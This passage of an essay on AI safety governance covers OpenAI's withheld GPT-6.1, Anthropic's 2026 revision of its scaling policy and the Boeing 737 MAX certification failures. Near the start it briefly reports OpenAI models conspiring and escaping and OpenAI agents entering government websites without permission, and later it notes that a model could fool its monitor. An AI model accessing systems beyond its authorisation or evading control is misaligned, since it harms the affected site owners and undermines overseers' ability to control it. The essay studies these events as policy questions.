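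Outside pressure on OpenAI was also growing. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, blamed the company for having "allowed" its models to conspire and escape. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and shortly after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission. Some people suspected that the cancellation was a publicity stunt to make the model sound powerful. Jackson doubts this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

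The second reading explains the timing better, though not completely. OpenAI's August 7 finding came from evaluations under a framework it first published in 2023, and concerned a model that wasn't involved in the July incident. The company might have delayed Astra even without that incident. But in February it launched GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards that critics thought its framework required, which suggests that it would have been less strict.

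The two readings are compatible, because one concerns what the precautions required and the other why OpenAI adopted them. If OpenAI could take these precautions in August, it could almost certainly have taken most of them in June. The incident changed how much the company thought it stood to lose without them.

### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right call on GPT-6.1 but found it "incredibly worrying that OpenAI is the one making this call at all." A company profits from having the best model, and even if OpenAI stays careful, a competitor may not. The academics quoted by the Science Media Centre mostly agreed. Barez wanted independent oversight, and Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable rules written by governments. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that people were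 even debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

The comparison with cars supports Jackson's argument more than it supports OpenAI. A carmaker has to meet legal safety standards, while OpenAI itself set the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet. But an outside authority would depend on the company for access and information, and it might be slow. In August, the US government was still working out how to evaluate models before release, and companies didn't know how long a review would take.

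A company doesn't need permission to keep a dangerous product off the market, so the objection applies mainly to the models OpenAI did release. A regulator with the power to block GPT-6 Astra could have asked why AISI's results looked so much worse than OpenAI's own. It could also have made OpenAI explain how GPT-6.2 differed from GPT-6.1. OpenAI has called for shared safety standards, most recently in *People must remain in control of the future*.

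### The case questions

| Question | Hacking tests, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, released in September | GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which precaution was missing? | Strong enough isolation, and probably full monitoring | None of the five, though nobody outside had a veto | None |
| Was it available? | Mostly, since OpenAI already had stronger safeguards on its public products | Yes | Yes |
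| What did it cost, or what would it have cost? | About 20% more computing power for monitored work, and a rebuilding of research systems | About four weeks, some halted training and some annoyed users | The October launch, and perhaps some customers |
| Who decided? | Not public | OpenAI's leaders, under its framework | Not public, though the head of safety systems explained it |
| What reason did they give? | Afterwards, that reduced safeguards allowed full testing | Before launch, that the safeguards were sufficient | Before launch, that the model missed the bar |
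| Was unsolved alignment the obstacle? | Not to isolation or monitoring | No, though it made the tests less reliable | No, it was the reason for holding back |

GPT-6.1 is the most useful of the three for judging whether the difficulty of alignment excuses skipping precautions. OpenAI couldn't make the model reliably honest and obedient by October, and it had no way to prove that any model was. But it could measure that GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessors, and that was enough reason to stop the launch.

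## Anthropic's changed safety policy and the problem of holding back alone

OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 only after seeing the test results. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 that it would stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe. In the earlier cases, nobody was on record as calling a precaution pointless before skipping it, but Anthropic made a version of that argument publicly and in advance.

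### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first version of its safety framework. "Scaling" means making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help a criminal much. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

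Each level had its own list of safeguards. If Anthropic could build a model before it could build the safeguards, it would pause scaling, delay the release, or both.

The company planned to test for the next level every time a model's effective computing power quadrupled. It wanted the tests to trigger a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase away from danger. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could grow only fourfold before the next, so it would still be short of the danger. If a warning came and the safeguards weren't ready, staff would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it hadn't, training would resume only when the safeguards were in place.

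Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said the fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It said it might loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

The promise was never completely firm, because Anthropic's board could change the policy, but the company presented it as something it would do alone. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government's AI safety efforts, says the company was "unilaterally adopting" these rules and calls the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable part. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also describes the first version of the policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling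 Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing level 3 protections. The most demanding standards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One of these standards is to make a strong argument that even a malicious employee with full access couldn't use the company's models to cause a catastrophe.

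Anthropic mostly replaced the promise with disclosure. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, must approve the report too. This extra approval is a useful check because it makes the argument about rivals harder to use casually.

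Anthropic still promises to delay its most powerful future models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also promises to delay them if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the catastrophic risk. It makes no such promise for the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

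Even the first of these promises can expire before the safeguards are ready, because it holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to finish its safeguards. It would wait until its rivals had nearly caught up, and would then be free to go ahead before the safeguards were finished.

Anthropic has since softened the revision slightly. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when no rule required it. This is a statement of intent, and outsiders couldn't easily tell if Anthropic ignored it.

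### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic (2026) said it changed its safety policy because it couldn't tell clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had become less interested in safety rules, and one company couldn't meet the highest standards alone.

The trouble with thresholds is easiest to see in biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are. Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. The company had the same trouble judging whether its models could automate AI research. Two weeks before it rewrote its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold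 for this ability, but admitted that reaching this conclusion required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

The highest standards were unachievable for a different reason. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers is currently impossible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

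Anthropic's argument about rivals has five steps:

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on every developer, so one company can't make it low alone.
2. If one company stops to build safeguards, others may continue without them.
3. The companies with the weakest protections then set the pace.
4. The company that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier, and it loses influence over how AI develops.
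5. Stopping alone could therefore leave the world less safe than carrying on.

Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a longer case in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of its models reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching safeguards by then without pausing, possibly for years. Other companies weren't far behind, and he thought some of them would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also didn't expect a pause to alarm governments into acting, because the evidence was so unclear that they would probably see it as "crying wolf".

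Karnofsky also thought the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop, so they felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't, though he didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions. This is one of his better points, because it applies even if he is wrong about competitors. But a company could also reduce that pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

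### What Anthropic has to assume

The first three steps of the argument could all be true without making a pause harmful, so Anthropic has to assume something more. Suppose, hypothetically, that over some period its own models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's have a 5% chance. If the two risks are independent, the total is about 5.95%. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 5%, so stopping alone still helps, though much less than Anthropic would like.

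In this example, a pause would be harmful only if Anthropic's absence raised the rival's risk from 5% to more than 5.95%. That could happen if the rival depended on Anthropic's safety research, if Anthropic's example and lobbying were keeping the rival more careful, or if Anthropic's customers moved to the rival and their money helped it grow faster. So the argument depends largely on step four, the value of having a careful company at the frontier. Anthropic has a financial interest in believing that this value is high.

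There is some evidence that it has value. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the 2023 policy, and later laws in California, New York and Europe drew on the same principles. But this also supports the old policy, because Anthropic influenced its rivals partly by making a promise before they did. Anthropic also met the level 3 standard alone, at what it called reasonable cost. Karnofsky himself believes that Anthropic wouldn't have made its models as resistant to misuse without a policy much like the old one.

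The assumption about rivals also depends on how long a pause lasts. Karnofsky didn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Since then, OpenAI has twice stopped some of its most valuable training. Those pauses lasted only weeks and followed security incidents, so they are little evidence of whether a company could stop for years and stay competitive. But they show that a company can stop briefly to fix a specific problem and still release leading models that autumn.

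The strength of Anthropic's argument also depends on the kind of harm. It is strongest for the misuse of equally capable models and weakest for everyday failings such as sycophancy. A criminal who wants help with a weapon can go to whichever company has the weakest safeguards, so one company's strict rules may achieve little if a comparable model is available elsewhere. But a company that stops its chatbot from encouraging delusions protects its own users, even if a rival's chatbot still encourages them.

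Anthropic also uses the argument mainly against long pauses and safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build. It doesn't claim that testing models, releasing them in stages or publishing results is futile, and it added reporting duties in the same document. The argument would therefore do little to justify a company's decision to skip a week of testing.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI had used a similar argument in April 2025 for the clause in its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that the world would already have become more dangerous and its own safeguards could do less about it. To use the clause, the company would have to confirm the facts, acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, stay more protective than the rival, and share evidence that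 it was doing so. It could relax its requirements only for the type of capability concerned, such as hacking.

These conditions make OpenAI's clause narrower than Anthropic's revision in one respect, because OpenAI has to wait until a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic gave up its promise in anticipation. But OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken existing safeguards, while Anthropic promised to keep the ones it had.

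| Question | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards for a more dangerous model aren't ready? | It pauses training or delays release | It must delay its most powerful models only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have contained the risk | It withholds the model, and at the Critical level halts development |
| What if a rival is careless? | Nothing changes, except in an extreme emergency | It has no duty to wait | It may relax its safeguards, on conditions |
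| What must it disclose if it goes ahead because of rivals? | Its case for an emergency exception, as far as possible | A comparison with competitors, and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation | The change, and evidence that it is still more protective |

"More protective" is a weak condition on its own. If OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still meet it. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large drop, particularly if OpenAI's model is more capable or has more users. But OpenAI would judge that risk itself while losing customers to a less careful competitor.

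### Claude Mythos Preview

About six weeks after withdrawing its promise, Anthropic held back a model anyway. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but didn't offer it to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

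This was a strict form of staged release. The company had planned for something like it in 2023, when it wrote that it might offer a dangerous model only to "a select group of vetted users".

Anthropic gave up sales to the general public and offered its partners up to $100 million in free use. In return, it got a close working relationship with some of the world's largest technology companies, which would pay for further use, and a lot of publicity for how powerful its model was. It could also keep using the model itself. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the restriction cost Anthropic money overall, but it clearly cost much less than a pause in training would have.

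The release doesn't refute Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, because the company never stopped developing models. But it is a good answer to the cruder claim that restraint is useless if a rival will soon release something similar. If a software company fixes a flaw during a three-month head start, the flaw is still fixed when the rival's model arrives. OpenAI makes much the same point in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which cites the idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use the best models before powerful hacking tools become widespread. The window exists only if the companies with those models don't release them to everyone at once.

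### What the critics said

Much of the criticism of the new policy came from people who had believed the commitments in the old one. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He thought the company should have described it from the start as an internal document that it could change at any time. He objected to a promise to pause that a company can drop when it is time to pause, writing, "That's not how commitments work." Another critic said people had made career decisions because of the promise.

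Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change and that early proposals for such policies had included escape clauses. One proposal let a company continue if others were racing ahead, but only after it had exhausted other options and openly stated that its work was no longer safe. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving a firmer impression, but said he had seen few specific examples of people who had relied on the promise. He defends changing the policy better than he defends what Anthropic told people. A company can reasonably revise a policy that works badly, but if it used a firm promise to recruit staff and win trust, it owes those people more than a reminder that the policy could always change.

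Others worried about the effect on competitors. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes the question, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Karnofsky thought honesty was better than a promise that companies would abandon under pressure, and he hoped rivals would copy the Risk Reports. He may be right, but regulators and competitors could also conclude that companies drop safety promises once they become hard to keep.

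Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion objected that Anthropic treated political will as something it couldn't influence. They wanted the company to say loudly that it couldn't keep the risk low without regulation, and that a pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky had written that "We can’t leave this up to the companies" was true, but one critic complained that he had buried this in the middle of a long essay. Another pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stood to become a billionaire when the company went public, and that Karnofsky would benefit through his marriage. Their financial interest is a good reason to want somebody else to check their argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

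### Rules for everyone

By the autumn of 2026, the leaders of both companies were asking for common rules. Amodei called for a slowdown in September and set out a plan for legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and give the government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

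OpenAI moved in the same direction. In September, Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and called for shared standards on when companies should slow down or stop. In November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later, on November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea. They want companies to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to raise that limit only as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

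They suggest perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", as a common measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of 10 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. In 2023, Anthropic suggested using a closely related measure to decide when to run its tests. Perplexity takes little computation and is less ambiguous than a test of dangerous biology. But it measures general ability rather than danger or honesty, and two models with the same score could behave very differently after further training. Companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

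Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did say that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would stop cautious companies from being left behind.

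Common rules would remove the second step of Anthropic's argument. If every company has to stop at the same point, a careful company can stop without letting a careless one take the lead. In the made-up example, a pause would remove both Anthropic's 1% risk and the rival's 5% risk for as long as it lasted. If somebody checked compliance, a company would also no longer have to guess whether its rivals would stop too.

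How much force the rules need depends on what the companies want. If they all want to slow down together but fear going first, a voluntary agreement with good inspections might be enough. Karnofsky doubted this in February, because he thought some companies would race ahead even if others stopped. Since then, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, have backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Their support commits them to little until there is a rule to obey, so it is only modest evidence against Karnofsky's view. A national law would also leave foreign companies free to continue, and Lehane accepts that compatible international standards will be necessary.

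Common rules wouldn't remove the pressure on a company to find that its own model is just below a threshold, and a legal limit could even increase it. Outside testing and evaluators inside the companies are therefore an essential part of Amodei's plan.

### Whether common rules would entrench the leaders

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford lawyers, outside tests and detailed safety documentation more easily than a new competitor can. They would also strongly influence the standards, because they know the technology best and have already built the systems the law might require.

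Lehane answers that the strictest rules should apply only to the handful of rich companies with the most capable models, not to start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. He also argues that the leading companies largely write their own rules today, so publicly accountable standards would reduce their power. Limiting the rules this way deals with most of the worry about small companies, but it does less for a company about to reach the frontier, which would face the full burden of the rules just as it became a serious rival.

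The effect on competition also depends on the type of rule. An expensive approval process favours whoever can pay for it. A firm limit on capability would hurt the leaders, who would have to wait at the limit while others caught up. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would probably set the leaders back most as well, because they have the strongest models to help build the next ones. Altman and Brockman's proposal could help or hurt the leaders, depending on who decides whether a company's safeguards are good enough to pass a threshold. Sacks has a point if the leading companies make that decision.

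## The Boeing 737 MAX: aviation safety rules under commercial pressure

Aircraft makers already follow the kind of common rules that Amodei and Altman want for AI. In the United States, a manufacturer can't sell an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design, and the agency can ground any aircraft type that turns out to be dangerous. The FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), its testimony to Congress, reports that the risk of a fatal airline accident in the country had fallen by 94% since 1997, and that one passenger had died in more than 90 million flights over the previous ten years. But the testimony was about the 737 MAX, which the FAA had approved and which had crashed twice in less than five months.

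### How an airliner gets approved

A manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which covers a design rather than a single aircraft. Its engineers list the ways each system could fail and work out how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures into five classes and gives a rough limit on how often the serious ones may happen. A hazardous failure, which could kill a few people, may happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. A catastrophic failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

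Nobody can test an aircraft for billions of hours, so engineers calculate that probability from the larger failure probabilities of individual parts. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. If two such sensors fail independently, both will be wrong in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours, and a computer that compares them can stop using them when they disagree. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers also look for a common cause, such as lightning or a mechanic's mistake, that could disable both.

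A second rule needs no arithmetic. With very narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

### What one in a billion means

The number comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours and that failures of the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of these accidents. They therefore allowed one accident caused by system failure in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of once in a billion hours.

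A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours still allows accidents in a large fleet. FAA staff later assumed that 4,800 MAX aircraft would fly for 30 years. If each flies 3,000 hours a year, or about eight hours a day, the fleet flies 432 million hours. A failure exactly at the limit would then happen 0.43 times on average, with roughly a one-in-three chance of happening at all. If the aircraft had 100 different possible failures, each exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer about 43 catastrophes on average.

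In practice, most failures have to be much rarer than the limit. The FAA warns that its numbers aren't goals for the accident rate, and that a good calculation isn't enough if experience shows that the failure happens.

### Reporting, investigating and grounding

Aviation also depends on learning from what the engineers missed. Through voluntary programmes, airline staff can confidentially report hazards, including those that harmed nobody. After a crash, the country where it happened normally leads the investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this, and it is separate from the FAA and can criticise it. The board can only recommend changes, but the FAA can order airlines to change their aircraft or procedures, and can ground an aircraft type.

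Keeping the investigators separate is sensible because an agency that approved an aircraft has a reason to defend its decision.

### A second sensor that the software ignored

The fullest account of the MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they received an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

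The first 737 dates from 1967, and Boeing designed the MAX as an update to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from testing the aircraft's electronics to save money.

Boeing had much more money at stake in pilot training. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without time in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, and nearly $400 million if Southwest bought them all. The FAA eventually accepted a course that took about two hours.

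The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The MAX had two sensors, one on each side, that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air, but MCAS used only one of them.

The failure analysis should have caught this, but Boeing assumed that pilots would notice and correct the problem in time if a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, so it didn't treat the software as critical to safety. Federal guidance assumes that pilots react to such a fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told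 the FAA.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds, but the company didn't redo the failure analysis. Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing employees did many of the safety checks on the FAA's behalf. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) notes that Congress had encouraged such delegation. Delegation makes some sense because a manufacturer's engineers know the design best, but they also depend on the manufacturer for their jobs. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". In 2013, one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older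 system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In 2015, one asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS, but Boeing kept the design.

Boeing couldn't blame any of this on unsolved scientific problems, because the second sensor was already on the aircraft and the company had run the simulator test.

### Two crashes and the months between them

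On October 28, 2018, a faulty replacement sensor caused MCAS to activate wrongly on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not how the crew had solved the problem. Including that might have saved the people on the plane's next flight. The next day, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

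Boeing and the FAA responded within about a week with advisories on how to handle the fault. Neither advisory mentioned MCAS by name, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft. Boeing described the system to airlines on November 10, after some had asked.

In December, FAA staff estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, with more than 2,900 deaths. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives that life as 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45. Over 30 years, at 3,000 hours a year per aircraft, 15.4 crashes would be one every 28 million flight hours, or about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, which the agency expected by July 2019.

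A rough calculation shows why waiting might have looked acceptable. The FAA estimated fifteen crashes in 30 years for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. With about 400 in service, the same rate implies about a one-in-forty chance of a crash before July. However, the estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would handle the fault correctly. Of the two flights known to have had the fault by then, one had crashed and the other had needed an extra pilot. If one crew in four failed, the chance of another crash before July would be nearly 50%.

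The FAA was also slow to understand the system it had approved. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that FAA engineers didn't fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash and began asking Boeing detailed questions only in January 2019. FAA managers were still reviewing the resulting report when the second aircraft crashed. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAXs in the meantime. The agency's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, later told the committee that he didn't know the details of the estimate of 15 crashes.

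On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Even if all 387 MAXs that existed by then had flown 3,000 hours a year since the first entered service 22 months earlier, two crashes would be about one per million flight hours, nearly a thousand times the limit. Two crashes are too few to give a precise rate, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be bad luck.

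Between the crashes, the FAA said it lacked the data to justify a grounding. HSToday reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general later found the agency's response broadly in line with its own procedures for assessing risk. That may clear the staff who followed the procedures, but it reflects badly on the procedures themselves, because the FAA knew the software was dangerous enough to need replacing and relied on pilots to cope until it was replaced.

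### The grounding and the 2020 law

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13. In *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, Phelps quotes the inspector general's explanation that the FAA waited because the first data from Ethiopia weren't detailed enough to compare with the Lion Air crash. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again on November 18, 2020, after 20 months, and this time it did the compliance checks itself. But Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

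Boeing and the FAA suggested that the original approval had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that the rules needed fixing if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, and Congress changed them in December 2020.

*Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability*, from Senator Cantwell's office, summarises the new law, many sections of which address a particular failure in the MAX case. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. They can't offer customers rebates tied to pilot training. The FAA can't delegate checks on critical features such as flight controls until it has verified the assumptions about how pilots will react. Supervisors who threaten the employees doing delegated checks face fines, and manufacturers must give staff a confidential way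 to report hazards. If a fatal accident shows that an aircraft needs changes, the FAA must give Congress the results of its risk analysis.

The law hasn't fixed every problem. In January 2024, a badly installed panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight, though nobody was seriously hurt, according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes "are not effective".

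### Aviation and AI, precaution by precaution

| Precaution | Airliners in the United States | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The manufacturer must analyse failures to a standard that the FAA sets | The European Union requires evaluations; California mostly holds companies to tests they chose themselves |
| Staged release | Test flights come first, and the fleet then grows only as fast as the factory can build | Companies decide, and an update can reach every user in a day |
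| Power to block a launch | The FAA must approve the design | In the United States, the company normally decides |
| Published safety report | The detailed analysis goes to the regulator, mostly in confidence | Companies usually publish a system card, and California requires a report from large developers |
| Incident response | Staff report hazards in confidence, outsiders investigate crashes, and the FAA can ground a type | Companies must report some incidents, but they mostly investigate themselves and decide whether to withdraw a model |

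The largest gap between aviation and AI is in the power to block a launch. The FAA used this power badly with the MAX, but Boeing still had to persuade somebody outside the company. Delegating safety checks to Boeing's employees was a weak point in aviation's system. AI relies mostly on developers' own employees to judge new models, and those employees have no regulator to report to.

Outside investigation of AI developers is nearly as weak. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors usually get access to confidential information through private contracts that let developers influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Boeing did not negotiate such terms with the crash investigators.

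AI companies do better than aviation on public reporting, at least when they publish their system cards. Boeing's ten-second simulator test did not become public for seven years. OpenAI and Anthropic normally publish system cards at launch, so outsiders might have read about a comparable result that day if the company had chosen to include it.

AI companies can also withdraw a product much more easily than aircraft makers can. OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o in about a day, while airlines had to manage without the MAX for 20 months. A company that can go back to last month's model has less reason to wait for proof than a regulator deciding whether to ground hundreds of aircraft. However, a company can't withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded to their own computers.

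AI companies can also easily release models in stages, but they have to choose to, whereas aircraft enter service gradually because they take time to build. Boeing needed 22 months to put 387 MAXs into service, and the faults appeared while the fleet was still small. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o's responses more flattering reached everyone in about a day.

### Where the comparison breaks down

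Aircraft engineers work with well-understood physics and can measure how often a sensor fails or how long a metal part lasts. Nobody can list all the ways a frontier model might misbehave, let alone give each one a probability. Multiplying the small probabilities that each safeguard fails is also risky, because the failures may not be independent. If a company trains a model and its monitor in similar ways, the same trick may fool both.

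For now, AI companies can't honestly promise aviation's failure rate of one in a billion, and testing alone can't establish it. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a rate of one in 10,000 would therefore take 30,000 clean conversations, and supporting one in a billion would take 3 billion. Even then, the result would apply only to conversations like the ones in the test.

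But aviation safety depends less on the number than it seems to. The FAA treats probabilities as an aid to engineering judgement. For complex software, it also relies on checks of how the manufacturer developed the system, because methods designed for simple parts may miss how complicated ones interact. The rule against single failures doesn't require estimating a probability, and AI developers already aim for something similar when they layer their safeguards. The MAX failed because Boeing misjudged how pilots would react to its software, not because the physics was difficult, and this kind of mistake is familiar in AI.

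Aviation has also had decades to develop its rules, often after people died. Regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure in the 1960s, and the FAA adopted it in 1982, but the agency still didn't require manufacturers to have a full safety management system when Congress intervened in 2020. It would be unfair to expect equally mature rules for AI after a few years. Approval as slow as aviation's might also take longer than a model stays current, since companies release new ones every few months. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Still, lawmakers can adopt a confidential reporting system or a ban on paying customers for a lenient safety ruling before an AI disaster happens, because neither requires a scientific breakthrough.

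The MAX is also evidence that formal rules can weaken under commercial pressure. The simulator requirement created some of that pressure, because a single regulatory decision could cost Boeing hundreds of millions of dollars. A legal danger threshold for AI could create similar pressure, so someone other than the developer should measure whether a model crosses it. Congress tried a similar remedy in aviation when it limited the FAA's delegation of certification work to manufacturers.

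Although the aviation safety rules failed, they were still better than having none. They gave the FAA the authority to ground the fleet and make Boeing fix the software before the planes returned to service. Without these rules, airlines and passengers would have had to decide for themselves whether Boeing's repair was good enough.

### Whether aircraft are too mild a comparison

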